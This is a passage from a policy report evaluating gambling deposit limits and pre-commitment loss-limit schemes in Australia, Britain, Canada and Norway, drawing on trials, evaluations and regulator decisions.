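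Since May 2019, online betting companies in Australia have had to make customers either set a deposit limit or opt out of having one. The University of Sydney's *Voluntary betting controls are a bad gamble* (2021) describes a study of 40,000 customers in which an opt-out policy radically changed betting behaviour, while the great majority of customers who didn't have to use such tools didn't use them. Most of the 6,000 people who used deposit limits stuck to them for the year, but one in four loosened theirs.

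Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, tested whether messages could persuade people who had opted out to set a deposit limit. Their trial covered 26,560 customers of four Australian betting sites who had bet on at least five of the previous 30 days. The sites sent 22,743 of them a message by email or inside their account, and a reminder five days later if they hadn't responded. One version only described deposit limits, another mentioned that most users find them helpful, and the third recommended them as a way to manage spending. Of those who got a message, 161 (0.71%) set a limit, compared with three of the 3,817 (0.08%) who got none. That is about a ninefold increase, but it amounts to roughly six more people per thousand.

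The wording made no detectable difference. At the three companies that tracked emails, customers opened only about 31% of them. The best predictor of setting a limit was having used one before, which suggests the messages mostly brought back people who already liked the idea.

Hing, Browne and colleagues (2022), in *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia*, put much more work into the message. They had 3,141 regular bettors compare combinations of wording, framing and personal detail, and used the results to build the best message they could. They then texted it to some of the 1,249 bettors recruited for a trial, weekly or fortnightly, for four weeks. About half of the participants completed the follow-up survey. The message had no significant effect on their attitudes, intentions or whether they set a deposit limit.

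Even so, 18.4% of the participants without a deposit limit set one during those four weeks, whether or not they got the message. Hing and her co-authors think the survey at the start may have prompted them by making them think about their own betting. That would be useful if it held up, since a questionnaire is cheap, but everyone in the trial had taken the survey, so there was no comparison group. The participants had also volunteered for a study of betting and reported their own behaviour, which could explain much of the gap between the 18.4% and the 0.71% in Heirene and Gainsbury's account data.

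Asking people to reflect can also put them off setting a limit. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021) reports a second trial with bet365, which tested two commitment devices on 23,592 existing customers. One version of the limit page invited customers to write down the advice they would give to someone else setting a limit. Another asked them to pick their reason for setting one from a list. The company then texted them their advice or reason as a reminder. Customers could skip either task and still set a limit. On the ordinary page, 4.4% of invited customers set a limit, compared with 3.6% on the page with the advice box and 2.9% on the page with the list of reasons.

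Extra text and an extra decision may have been enough to make people give up, much as a small hassle eliminated almost all demand for a deadline in Laibson's example. The researchers also suggest that some customers felt uncomfortable thinking about why they needed a limit. Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, reviewed 55 studies and concluded that uptake is low partly because gamblers think the tools are meant for people who already have a problem.

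Estimates of how many people in Britain use limits vary. The Gambling Commission's *Exploring consumer journeys using deposit limits* (2025) reports a June 2024 survey of 1,019 adults who had gambled in the past year on something other than the National Lottery or scratchcards. Of these, 25% had at some point used some kind of financial limit. The Behavioural Insights Team estimates that about one in five gambling accounts has a deposit limit. *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis report* (Collerton, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates as low as 8% for the use of tools such as financial limits. On any of these estimates, most people who gamble online do so without a limit. Lack of awareness isn't the main obstacle, since 79% of the people in the Commission's survey knew that financial limits existed.

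### The size of the number

A limit also has to be low enough to matter. In Hing and her co-authors' trial, 54% of the people who already had a deposit limit had set it to at least double their usual deposit, and 14% to at least ten times their usual deposit. In Britain, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, more than a third of accounts with deposit limits have limits above £50,000.

The menu may be part of the problem. On bet365's ordinary page, customers picked a limit from a list that went up to £100,000. People often base a choice on the first number they see, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. The Behavioural Insights Team's first bet365 trial, the one with 45,000 invitations, tested whether high numbers on the menu led people to set high limits. A third of the customers saw the ordinary menu, a third saw one that stopped at £250, and a third saw an empty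 box where they could type an amount. All three groups could still set limits of up to £100,000.

Among the 1,731 people who set a limit, those who saw the shorter menu chose limits an estimated 45% lower than those who saw the ordinary menu, and those who saw the empty box chose limits 46% lower. Roughly the same share of each group set a limit, so the change to the page, which took no options away, probably caused this large difference.

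The mean limit on the ordinary menu was £1,601 a day, but the median was about £14, mostly because a few people chose enormous limits. The shorter menu lowered the median to about £8, and the empty box lowered it to about £7. The change in pounds was clearest among higher limits. The top quarter of limits started at £100 a day on the ordinary menu and about £67 on the other two pages. Someone with a limit of £67 a day can still deposit about £2,000 a month. The very high averages in the commitment-device trial were also daily figures, and the medians there were only £25 to £33.

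Lower limits did not clearly lead to lower deposits. Over the next 30 days, limit-setters shown the shorter menu deposited an estimated 4.4% less than those shown the ordinary one, and those shown the empty box deposited an estimated 18% less. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers calculated that reliably detecting an 18% drop would have required 9,750 limit-setters, more than five times as many as they had. Across all 43,002 customers with usable data, including the large majority who set no limit, deposits were about the same in every group.

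An 18% reduction would be worthwhile if real, so the result for the empty box is better read as unresolved than as a failure. But a lower limit might not affect deposits, simply because it can still be well above what a customer deposits. A limit of £14 a day allows about £430 over 30 days, and the median customer in the trial deposited £100, so half that limit would still be more than twice what such a customer deposits. Customers who did reach their limits could also raise them, which bet365 allowed after 24 hours. About one in six limit-setters removed theirs altogether within the month. They had deposited an average of £768, compared with £310 among those who kept their limits, so the customers who removed their limits tended to be the ones the limits were most likely to affect.

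A company could go further and fill in a number for the customer. The Behavioural Insights Team tested this in an online experiment with 2,114 British adults, who chose a limit on a mock gambling site. One group could set a limit or leave the box empty, and another had to type in an amount. A third group had to have a limit, but the box already contained £50, which they could type over. The last group also started with £50 but had to take an extra step to change it.

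| Version | Average limit |
|---|---|
| Optional, empty box | £77 |
| Mandatory, empty box | £80 |
| Mandatory, £50 filled in | £62 |
| Mandatory, £50 filled in, extra step to change it | £57 |

Requiring people to choose a limit meant that everyone had one, but the limits were just as high as when the choice was optional. The average of £77 leaves out the 10% of the optional group who set no limit. Filling in £50 in advance did lower the limits. Most participants didn't feel that it restricted them much, even with the extra step, and six in ten supported mandatory limits.

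If this result holds on real gambling sites, whoever sets the default largely determines the limits customers end up with. The researchers chose £50 fairly arbitrarily, and a company could just as easily fill in £5,000. The effect may well be smaller on real sites, though, because nobody in the experiment was about to gamble with their own money and the highest limit they could enter was £500. Collerton and her co-authors acknowledge that what works in such experiments often doesn't work in practice. For example, when they sent messages about gambling tools through a British bank's app, customers engaged with the messages but didn't change their behaviour. A default also does nothing for customers who replace it, and heavy gamblers have the most reason to do so.

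### Whether limits reduce losses

Several studies have followed people who set limits and found that they went on to gamble less. Heirene and Gainsbury compared 153 of the people who set a limit during their trial with 153 randomly chosen customers of the same sites who didn't. Among people who had lost around A$150 over the previous 90 days, losses in the next 90 days fell by A$323 more for limit-setters than for the others. Among those who had lost around A$530, they fell by A$272 more. The difference wasn't significant for people who had lost about A$1,000 or A$1,500, but the comparison group included very few people with losses that heavy, only 17 at the highest level.

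The sites randomly chose which customers got a message, but the customers chose whether to set a limit, so this part of the study isn't a randomized result. Suppose a man loses A$500 and resolves to cut back. When the message arrives, he sets a limit, and he also deletes the betting app. His losses would have fallen without the limit, but the whole drop is attributed to the limit in this comparison. Heirene and Gainsbury adjusted for how much people had gambled before, which deals with the tendency of an unusually bad spell to be followed by a more normal one, but they had no way to adjust for a decision to cut back.

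The randomized part of the trial can't show whether limits reduce losses, because too few people responded by setting one. Even if a limit halved a customer's losses, an extra six limit-setters per thousand would reduce the average loss by only about 0.3%. The researchers also couldn't see whether people moved their betting to other sites. Responsible Wagering Australia, an industry body, paid for part of the study, and its members supplied the data.

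*The effects of voluntary deposit limit-setting on long-term online gambling expenditure* (Griffiths, Auer and Hopfgartner, 2020) is a larger study of this kind. It covers about 49,500 customers over a year, of whom only 1.31% (about 650) set a deposit limit. According to Riley and colleagues' summary, heavy gamblers who set a limit reduced their spending significantly more than heavy gamblers who didn't. This is encouraging because the trials provide the least evidence about heavy gamblers. But these customers chose to set limits, and heavy gamblers who join such a small minority are probably unusual in other ways, such as being worried about their gambling.

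Commercial ties are another reason for caution. The customer records came from the operator Kindred, according to SBC News' *New academic study details first insights on player deposit limits* (2020). Two of the three authors worked for a private company, neccton, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, Mary Ann Liebert, Inc. The finding may still be right, but an independent team should replicate it before governments rely on it.

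The Australian trial by Hing and colleagues avoided such ties by recruiting bettors without the industry's help, and its results were less favourable. People who set a new limit of any kind during the four weeks bet on races slightly less often, but they didn't spend significantly less or report less harm. The 77 who set a deposit limit were more likely than others to increase their deposits. This comparison has the same weakness as the favourable ones. People may set a limit just as their gambling is getting worse, which would make the limit look useless or even harmful. The study could also easily have missed a real benefit, because it included so few new limits, covered only four weeks and relied on self-reported spending. Even so, over 93% of bettors with deposit limits in Hing and her co-authors' surveys found them helpful for managing their betting.

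*Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) is one of the few studies of maximums set by an operator. It used two years of records from the Austrian-based betting company bwin on 47,000 people who had registered in February 2005. By default, bwin refused deposits above €1,000 a day or €5,000 in 30 days, though it allowed more to customers who had won money or could show that they were wealthy. Customers could also set a lower limit for themselves. Only 160 people, or 0.3%, tried to deposit more than their limit allowed. The records don't show whether they had reached the company's limit or their own, so the number stopped by bwin's maximum may be smaller.

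The count is low partly because bwin introduced the limits about eight months into the study, after many customers had stopped playing, but mainly because the maximum was so high. Of the customers who never reached a limit, 95% never deposited more than €1,050 in any 30 days, about a fifth of what the company allowed. Broda and her co-authors reassured operators that limits like these would cost them little, which also suggests that the limits protect few people.

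After their first refused deposit, the 160 gamblers' average bet on matches that hadn't started rose from €21 to €44, while they placed somewhat fewer bets per day. The median bet rose only from €7 to €9, so a small number of people betting much larger sums explains most of the increase. Only five of the 160 stopped depositing. This shows that a refused deposit alone is not enough to make most heavy gamblers cut back. It doesn't show that the limit made things worse, because people reach a deposit limit when their gambling is increasing, and without a comparison group it is impossible to say how much they would have bet if bwin had accepted the money.

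### Britain's new rules

Britain has recently changed both when operators must ask for a limit and what they can call a deposit limit. Since the end of October 2025, online operators have had to prompt customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit. This is close to what Paf did with its second group, in which 38.8% set a limit. If British customers respond similarly, many more of them should set limits than if the tool were left in a menu. Paf's results give much less reason to expect a large fall in losses.

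Since June 2026, according to Collerton and colleagues, every online operator has also had to offer a gross limit, which counts only the money a customer pays in over a set period, and may use the name "deposit limit" only for this type. Some operators had been offering net limits, which take withdrawals into account. The Gambling Commission's survey used the example of Jane, who sets a limit of £200 a month, deposits £100 and later withdraws £50. She can deposit another £100 that month under a gross limit, or £150 under a net limit, because the withdrawal restores part of her allowance.

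A single definition of a deposit limit was overdue. The Commission asked 916 people how much Jane had left, half of them under the net limit and half under the gross one, after explaining how the limit worked and giving them the formula. Only 43% got the net limit right and 46% the gross limit, yet 48% of those who gave an answer for the net limit were at least 75% confident in it. The gross limit was barely easier to understand, so the main benefit of the rule is probably that a limit now means the same thing on every site. More people also said they would consider using a gross limit (32%) than a net one (20%). Most of those who wouldn't use either thought they could manage their gambling without one.

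The Behavioural Insights Team has called for every customer to start with a default limit based on affordability checks, and to have a single limit that applies across all operators. Under the present rules, the customer still chooses the amount, and an operator that has shown the prompt has met its obligation even if the customer sets a limit of £50,000.

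## Enforcing the limit: pre-commitment on gaming machines

A betting site can identify its customers because they have to log in. A gaming machine in a pub takes banknotes from anyone, so enforcing a player's chosen limit requires extra equipment and staff who make it work.

Suppose that Ana, an invented player, has set herself a loss limit of A$100 a day and goes out on a Friday night. For the limit to hold, five things have to happen:

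- The system identifies her, usually from a card she puts in the machine.
- It counts her losses on this machine and on any other she has played that day.
- It compares the total with her limit.
- It stops the machine when she has lost A$100.
- It keeps her from playing again until Saturday, at this venue or any other.

Schemes in Australia and Canada have had problems at each of these points. The most common problem is identification, because most of the schemes let people play without a card.

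### Cards that few people used

In a partial system, Ana can leave the card in her purse and play with cash, which bypasses her limit. From 2008, more than 70 venues in South Australia offered some version of pre-commitment. In a trial of one version, Worldsmart, people who chose to use the card cut their turnover (the total they staked) by 32%, according to the Australian Institute of Family Studies. The consultancy Deloitte Access Economics breaks down this result by risk group in *Social and Economic Impact of Electronic Gaming Machine (EGM) Reform* (2025), a study for Tasmania's Department of State Growth. Problem gamblers spent 56% less and moderate-risk gamblers 49% less, compared with 12% for low-risk gamblers and 5% for people with no gambling problem.

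These reductions were large, and largest among the people who most needed them. But the card users were volunteers, and many probably wanted to spend less anyway. A card also records play only while it is in the machine. If Ana takes hers out after losing A$60 and then loses another A$90 in cash, her account shows a loss of only A$60.

Other trials were less encouraging. Maxetag, a loyalty card with an optional spending limit, was piloted at two South Australian venues. At one, 1.8% of users set a limit, and at the other 0.8% did. More than half of these people went over their limit, though that was only nine people. Six of the nine didn't use the feature again.

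At the Sandgate RSL, a club in Queensland, 64 people used a similar card, and 18 of them set a limit. Their spending fell from A$64 to A$39, while the other card users' spending barely changed, from A$53 to A$52. The limit-setters were a very small group and started out spending more, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after a period of unusually high spending.

The Redcliffe RSL, another Queensland club, actively marketed its card. Only 13% of the 341 people who began using it used the pre-commitment options, and the rest used it only to play without cash. Of the 45 who set a daily limit, 30 exceeded it during the trial. Spending rose 4.4% among card users, compared with 1.35% among other players.

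The card itself may have contributed to that rise. Paying by card is quicker than feeding in notes, feels less like spending, and makes it easier to lose track. In a trial described in the Department of State Growth's study, spending rose only among card users who hadn't set a limit, while those who had set one cut their losses by an average of 8%. If that pattern is general, a cashless card with an optional limit could leave most of its users worse off than cash would.

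### Victoria's YourPlay

In December 2015, Victoria became the first Australian state to introduce a partial pre-commitment system, YourPlay, in every venue. Players could set limits on money or time, and a card from one venue worked in all the others. The technology caused few problems, and all 502 venues had installed the equipment and trained their staff before the launch.

Hardly anybody used YourPlay. Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of YourPlay*, found that sessions with a YourPlay card accounted for 0.01% of the money staked on machines in hotels and clubs in 2017/18. Other voluntary schemes had reached 0.8%, 1.2% and 13%, so the evaluators thought that 1% to 5% should have been achievable. Even if the cards had halved what their users would otherwise have staked, the total staked would have fallen by only about 0.01%. At 170 venues, nobody used a card all year.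 One venue manager told the evaluators that the system had not been a success, although it had been implemented successfully.

The evaluators sent researchers to hotels and clubs to try to sign up as ordinary customers would. They made 157 attempts.

| Result of the visit | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Working card with the requested limit | 24 |
| Working card, but without the limit as requested | 14 |
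| Card that didn't work | 31 |
| Loyalty card only | 30 |
| No card | 58 |

For a player in the second row, the system would have counted her losses correctly but compared them with the wrong limit, or with none. Victorian law required venues to offer YourPlay to anyone joining a loyalty scheme, but staff did so on only 31% of visits. On ten visits they discouraged the researcher from joining. Many staff didn't know how to issue a card or what identification to ask for.

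Whetton and colleagues attribute much of the low use to venues' lack of engagement, whether deliberate or not. Venues have a financial reason not to make an effort, since every limit that works costs them revenue. The evaluators recommended enforcing the existing penalties and enrolling loyalty-scheme members in YourPlay unless they opted out.

Among the few people who used the cards, between 23% and 28% said in surveys that they were more aware of their spending, and between 24% and 29% said it was easier to stick to their limits. Spending per session also fell as people used the card more often, except among those with a very high number of sessions. The evaluators think users were learning about their own habits or getting better at keeping to their limits. The people who kept using a card for months may also have been more careful to begin with.

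YourPlay cost A$57.1 million from 2014/15 to 2018/19. The two largest items in 2015/16 were a monitoring fee of A$7.8 million and A$4.2 million of depreciation on the card readers. Neither is likely to depend much on how many people use a card. The scheme cost about A$3,900 for each gambler who became better informed and about A$1,200 for each who experienced at least some reduction in harm. These figures depend heavily on how the evaluators, following the government department's own plan, split the total cost between informing gamblers and reducing harm, but low uptake made the cost per person high on any reasonable split.

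### Limits that players could click past

If Ana reaches her limit on a YourPlay machine in a pub, the machine pauses and shows her a message. She can click through it and carry on, or take out her card and play without it. The only consequence is that she stops earning rewards if the card is also a loyalty card. A soft limit like this may help someone who has lost track of her spending, but it does little for someone who knows she has lost A$100 and wants to win it back.

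Gamblers have long set a cruder limit by bringing a fixed amount of cash and leaving their bank cards at home. The Australian Institute of Family Studies notes that some go home repeatedly to fetch more money. The urge to gamble may pass during the trip, which takes much longer than clicking through a message.

Australia came fairly close to a stricter national system. In 2010 the Productivity Commission recommended a trial, then partial pre-commitment nationwide, and a full system by 2016. The federal parliament passed a gambling reform law in 2012, and officials drew up plans for the trial in 2013. But parliament changed the law in March 2014 and the trial never took place, leaving each state and territory to decide for itself. Sweden went further, and since 2013 has required everyone who plays its gaming machines to register and choose a daily time limit and daily and monthly spending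 limits.

### One player with several cards

Making the card compulsory closes the easiest way around a limit, but only if each person has one card. The Canadian province of Nova Scotia started a partial system called MyPlay in 2010. By 2012 it had made the card compulsory for all players, although setting a limit was still optional. To keep enrolment quick, the province let people get a card without showing identification.

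As a result, some people held several cards or enrolled again, so their spending records and limits didn't cover everything they played. A player with three cards could lose three times the limit, like someone with accounts at three separate sellers, even though this system was supposed to total all of a player's spending. Some people may have lost a card and picked up another, but that would weaken the limit as much as trying to dodge it.

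The province shut the system down in 2014. The Australian Institute of Family Studies says this followed pressure from gambling operators. The two reasons raised at the time were that revenue was falling as fewer people gambled, and that the system, because of the problems with its design, didn't seem to reduce harm. However, an evaluation of the earlier, partial version had found that people who used its features generally thought they were beneficial.

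Both reasons for closing it could be true, even though lower gambling revenue should mean less harm, if occasional players didn't bother to get a card while heavy players got two or three. The province would then have lost revenue from people at little risk and done almost nothing for the rest. Deloitte also expects the effort of registering to put off mostly occasional players. Without figures on who stopped playing, this is only a plausible explanation.

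Easy enrolment was a reasonable choice for a partial system, which needs as many users as it can get, because every extra step discourages people. YourPlay also offers an anonymous card for casual users. In a full system with hard limits, though, the limit depends on the identity check, so some inconvenience is unavoidable.

### Adding up losses across venues

Even a player with one verified card can get around a limit if venues track play separately. A central monitoring system prevents this by linking all the machines. In a 2024 Riotact article on the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), the territory around Canberra, a supporter of such a system explains that someone who reaches the limit at one club can't start again at another.

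Central monitoring is expensive. The ACT's machines use older technology, and according to the ACT Government's *Submission 011*, a cashless system covering the whole territory would need shared infrastructure such as central monitoring. A 2024 estimate put the cost at around A$180 million, or more than A$50,000 for each of the territory's about 3,500 machines.

The governing Labor party opposed the idea, even though it had promised compulsory accounts for players. Its gambling spokesperson, Marisa Paterson, argued that gaming machine revenue would have to pay for the system, which would lock in all 3,500 machines for the next 10 to 20 years. Shane Rattenbury of the Greens replied that the territory could introduce central monitoring over a shorter period and still gradually cut the number of machines. Paterson had a point about incentives, because a government that funds harm reduction from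 gambling losses has a reason to keep those losses going. But unless venues can share a running total of each player's losses, a loss limit only covers one venue at a time.

### Hard limits at Crown Melbourne

Victoria introduced hard limits at Melbourne's casino after a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, investigated its operator, Crown. Since 14 December 2023, anyone playing the casino's roughly 2,400 gaming machines has had to use a YourPlay card and set a limit on time or money. Players who reach their limit must stop until a new limit period begins. YourPlay can therefore enforce hard limits where the rules require them, even though it lets players in pubs click past theirs.

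The rules require players to have a limit but let them choose how high it is. As Thomas and colleagues pointed out, someone can therefore comply by choosing a limit too high to matter. Whetton and colleagues had already recommended in 2019 that the casino improve the script its staff used to help players set limits, so that the limits would suit each player's circumstances.

In August 2025 the state regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), censured Crown for two kinds of failure, detailed in *In the matter of disciplinary action against Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2025). Between 23 December 2023 and 21 July 2024, 22 customers who had reached a limit could still play before the next period began. By early August 2024, Crown had also given ten customers cards for accounts that weren't in their legal names.

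The VGCCC attributed the failures to inadequate staff training and found no systemic fault or deliberate wrongdoing. Crown had reported the 22 cases itself, retrained its staff and disciplined those involved. It also started checking changes to players' limits every week, which suggests that some of the 22 got past their limits because staff changed them, although this isn't stated in the decision. The VGCCC considered a fine but issued a letter of censure instead, partly because the customers involved were a small share of everyone who had played. In its public statement, *Crown Melbourne censured* (2025), the VGCCC threatened more serious action if there were further breaches.

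Some of the breaches happened within days of the new rules taking effect, so early difficulties in applying them explain part of the problem, but breaches continued for more than seven months. Thirty-two known cases is very few for a casino of this size, and it compares well with Redcliffe, where two-thirds of the people with a daily limit exceeded it. The true number at the casino is probably higher. If Ana borrowed a friend's card after reaching her own limit, the card would match a real person's account, and the casino might never notice.

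There is much less evidence on whether Crown's customers lose less money. The trade publication PubTIC's *Victoria puts off carded play* says the casino's revenue reportedly fell after the change, but gives no figure. A fall in revenue wouldn't show whether the savings went to the people who needed them, or how much the limits contributed, since some players will have stayed away to avoid the card. In 2025 a representative of the state's clubs complained in Club Management that the government hadn't released its evaluation of carded play at Crown. Norway has much better measurements of how hard limits affect losses on gaming machines.

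Crown's own transition isn't complete either. In October 2025 the state parliament debated a bill to give the company more time for some of the required reforms, particularly those on carded play and cashless gaming. One speaker said the original timetable had been too ambitious for the available technology (Parliament of Victoria, 2025).

### Victoria's trial in pubs and clubs

Victoria's government had planned to take the same approach in pubs and clubs. In 2023 Daniel Andrews, then premier, announced that players there would have to decide in advance how much they were willing to spend. Focus Gaming News' *Victoria looks set to introduce default AU$50 daily loss limit* describes a version of the plan that would have started everyone on a limit of A$50 a day, which they could change. Defaults clearly affected limits in the Behavioural Insights Team's online experiment, so this one could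 have made a difference even without a maximum.

Parliament passed a law on carded play, but the government postponed a trial scheduled for May and June 2025, saying it needed more time to examine best practice, according to Focus Gaming News' *Victoria Gambling Legislation Amendment Bill passed with delay on carded play trial*. The government also put off the statewide change until after the next election.

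The trial finally went ahead from September to November 2025 in all 43 gaming venues in Monash, Greater Dandenong and Ballarat. According to the Premier of Victoria's *New Trial To Help Prevent Gambling Harm* (2025), players would need a card, available on the spot, and could choose to set a loss limit. An earlier version of the announcement had said players would need to set limits. The gaming minister, Enver Erdogan, told parliament that this was an error, which his staff had quickly corrected, and that he had always described the trial as a test of compulsory cards (Parliament of Victoria, *Poker machines*, 2025).

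Katherine Copsey, a member of the upper house, argued that optional limits almost guaranteed low uptake and would produce little useful data on limit-setting. Monash Council (2025), whose area includes 15 of the venues, also said it didn't support the trial without mandatory, binding loss limits.

Copsey was right that the trial couldn't test hard limits, but it could still show how many people stop playing when they need a card, and how many set a limit once they have a card. As with Paf's registration form, uptake of limits may depend heavily on whether staff or the machine prompt players to set one when issuing the card.

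Measuring the effect on losses would be harder, because the trial lasted only three months and anyone who disliked the card could drive to a venue in the next council area. Erdogan promised a thorough evaluation, but a year after the trial ended, the government doesn't appear to have published one.

### Voluntary accounts in New South Wales

New South Wales has moved even more cautiously. Its regulator oversaw a trial of a phone app that linked players' bank cards to their gaming accounts. The app was optional, and players could still use a physical card or put banknotes in the machines. Liquor & Gaming NSW's *Small scale evaluation of a digital card app trial* reports that the venue and the manufacturer recruited only a very small number of participants. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how a statewide system would work, except that people are slow to adopt a new payment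 method when the old ones still work, as had already happened with YourPlay.

In August 2026 the state government announced a broad package of gambling reforms. The Drop's *Stronger Protections* lists monthly statements of gambling activity, a ban on gaming-related VIP programmes and new communications technology that would let machines support player accounts. The accounts will be voluntary, and the government has set no timetable for deciding whether to go further (News Of The Area, 2026).

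The package also limits the money a player can load into a new machine at once to A$500, while older machines will still accept up to A$5,000. This load-up limit slows players down but doesn't cap their losses, because a player who loses A$500 can load another A$500. The maximum bet stays at A$10 a spin, twice the maximum in most other states. A player betting that much on the Productivity Commission's example machine loses an average of A$1,200 an hour.

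The new communications technology could be the most important part of the package because it would make a full system possible later. The New South Wales Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, supports it partly for that reason. Victoria's experience suggests that having the technology in place does not guarantee that a government will make people use it.

### What a model predicts for Tasmania

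Tasmania planned the strictest system of any Australian state. Every player would have needed an account, with default loss limits of A$100 a day, A$500 a month and A$5,000 a year. Players could have lowered their limits at any time, or raised them by showing they could afford the losses. Players who reached a limit would have had to stop until the next period.

In its study for the state government, Deloitte estimated the effects by taking a 2021 survey of how much Tasmanians spend on the machines and applying assumptions drawn from small Australian trials and from reforms in Norway and Finland. Unlike the Australian trials, the study doesn't measure what happened to real players under these limits.

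| Gambler type | Median spend per session | Median spend per year | Mean spend per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-problem | A$20 | A$100 | A$416 |
| Low-risk | A$30 | A$240 | A$606 |
| Moderate-risk | A$100 | A$1,200 | A$5,391 |
| Problem | A$200 | A$3,600 | A$10,524 |

The survey figures suggest that the limits were set at about the right level to leave most players unaffected. A typical non-problem or low-risk gambler spends far less than A$100 in a session, while a typical problem gambler spends A$200. Deloitte says the daily limit would therefore halve the typical problem gambler's loss per session.

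It wouldn't necessarily halve their loss over a year. A problem gambler who now loses A$3,600 a year could lose the same amount in 36 visits of A$100, or three a month, without reaching the monthly or annual limit. Deloitte recognises this, but points out that people would have to gamble much more often to make up the difference. The annual limit matters more for the heaviest losers, who raise problem gamblers' mean loss above A$10,000. They would have to stop at A$5,000 unless they could show that they could afford to lose more.

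Deloitte modelled three scenarios to reflect the uncertainty. In the first, many people switch to other kinds of gambling rather than register. The central scenario assumes that most players register and that some spend a little more because paying is easier. In the third, most people's spending rises towards the limit because play is cashless and they tend to treat the limit as a target.

| Change, in A$ million a year | Significant substitution | Central | Maximum cashless effects |
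|---|---|---|---|
| Machine losses before the reform | 179.2 | 179.2 | 179.2 |
| Players put off by registration | −35.9 | −12.0 | −3.0 |
| Easier spending without cash | 0 | +11.2 | +70.9 |
| Limits and other protections | −68.4 | −86.4 | −116.0 |
| Extra losses on other gambling | +62.6 | +4.4 | +3.1 |
| Total after the reform | 137.4 | 96.3 | 134.3 |
| Change in machine losses | −58% | −49% | −27% |
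| Change including other gambling | −23% | −46% | −25% |

The scenario with maximum cashless effects is the most informative. Easier play adds A$70.9 million in losses, but total losses still fall by a quarter because the limits prevent even larger losses by people who would otherwise have exceeded them. On these assumptions, the same cashless cards without hard limits would have increased losses by more than a third. That makes it risky for a government to introduce cashless play before limits.

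Deloitte also projects that the number of problem gamblers would fall from 1,785 to between 1,225 and 1,365. In its central scenario, it estimates that the state's economy would gain A$230 million from 2024 to 2030, mainly because people with fewer gambling problems work more productively and cost public services less. The estimate leaves out the cost of building the system and the tax the government would lose on gambling revenue.

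The study assumes from the start that the reform reduces spending, both overall and among the heaviest-spending problem gamblers, so it can't confirm that the card would reduce spending and harm. Supporters of the card treated it as proof when the government published it in January 2026, and Meg Webb, an independent member of the state parliament, said it confirmed both effects. The study does provide a reasonable estimate of how large the reduction might be, and evidence that the overall result holds under some fairly pessimistic assumptions about how people would respond.

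### Tasmania drops the card and the ACT proposes one

The Tasmanian government abandoned the card in late 2024 after strong opposition from the hospitality sector, according to SoloAzar's *Tasmania introduces new gambling harm measures as cashless card reform is abandoned*. Deloitte's figures help explain the opposition. In the central scenario, the gaming-machine sector's contribution to the economy falls by A$432 million by 2030, and hotels and clubs recover only a small part of that from other spending.

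The government announced a substitute on the same day it released the study. Under the measures described in *New EGM harm minimisation measures implemented in Tasmania* (Abetz, 2026), gaming rooms in hotels and clubs will have to close for seven hours in every 24 instead of four. Facial recognition will help venues keep out people who have asked for a ban. Players will load money onto tickets of up to A$200, and a machine will hold no more than A$100 at a time. Eric Abetz, the state's treasurer, said the government wanted to protect vulnerable people while respecting everyone's right to make their own choices.

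The tickets lack most of what a loss limit needs. They don't identify the player, keep a running total or carry a daily limit, so someone who loses A$200 can buy another ticket. They also remove the need to handle cash at the machine, and Deloitte expected that part of the original reform to increase losses. Webb and other critics made this point, and objected that venues may now have cash machines again if these have facial recognition and a daily withdrawal limit. The charity Anglicare Tasmania acknowledged that the longer closing hours may help people who struggle to stop late at night, though Webb expected them to affect only a handful of venues.

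Abetz said Tasmania would keep watching what other states did about pre-commitment cards, but at the time Victoria had put off its statewide scheme and New South Wales had no compulsory one.

The ACT has since gone in the other direction. Its government had committed to introducing player accounts in 2026–27, and in November 2025 Paterson, by then the minister responsible, told a hearing of the ACT Legislative Assembly (2025) that a working group was considering personal loss limits and mandatory breaks. A bill followed in October 2026. According to *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues* (Tupikova, 2026), it would require every player to hold a verified account and set a loss limit, and would ban cash machines at gaming venues.

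Verified accounts would avoid Nova Scotia's problem with multiple cards, and requiring players to set a limit would go further than Victoria's trial. But players could still set a limit too high to matter unless the territory also capped how high it could be. The limit would also have to apply across clubs, which again raises the question of who would pay to link the machines.

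## Norway's mandatory loss limits

Norway has most of what the Australian schemes lacked. Customers of the state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, need an identified account for almost everything it sells, and the company keeps one running total of each customer's losses. Customers choose their own loss limit, up to a fixed maximum, and have to stop when they reach it. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) describes Norsk Tipping as the first gambling company in the world to set a maximum loss across all its games.

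Norway therefore offers the best available evidence on hard limits. But it also removed thousands of slot machines, restricted foreign competitors and started phoning gamblers who lost heavily, so it is hard to tell what the limits achieved on their own.

### From private slot machines to a single limit

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, which more than 100 private operators ran in shopping centres, grocery stores and bus stations. As more people sought treatment for gambling problems, the government decided to give Norsk Tipping a monopoly on the machines. The private operators sued, and the case went through all three levels of the Norwegian courts before the government won (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021, *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*). In the meantime, the government banned the machines from taking banknotes, starting in July 2006. The machines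 were removed at the end of June 2007.

Norsk Tipping introduced its replacement machines, called Multix, mainly from 2009, and installed only about a fifth as many as before. Players needed a card, and a central server enforced a maximum loss. In 2014 the company added online casino, bingo and scratch games to attract people who were using foreign sites, and these also had compulsory limits.

In October 2016, Norsk Tipping limited each customer's net losses across all its games to NOK 20,000 (about US$2,000) a month. The government extended the requirement to Norsk Rikstoto, the horse-racing monopoly, in 2021. In June 2023, Norsk Tipping cut the monthly maximum for customers under 20 to NOK 2,000.

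### How the limits fit together

Customers prove who they are with the electronic ID that Norwegians use for banking, and only paper scratch cards are exempt from registration. Before playing medium- or high-risk games, customers must set a personal monthly loss limit of up to NOK 20,000. Riskier games also have their own, lower maximums.

| Games | Daily maximum (NOK) | Monthly maximum (NOK) | Compulsory break after an hour |
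|---|---|---|---|
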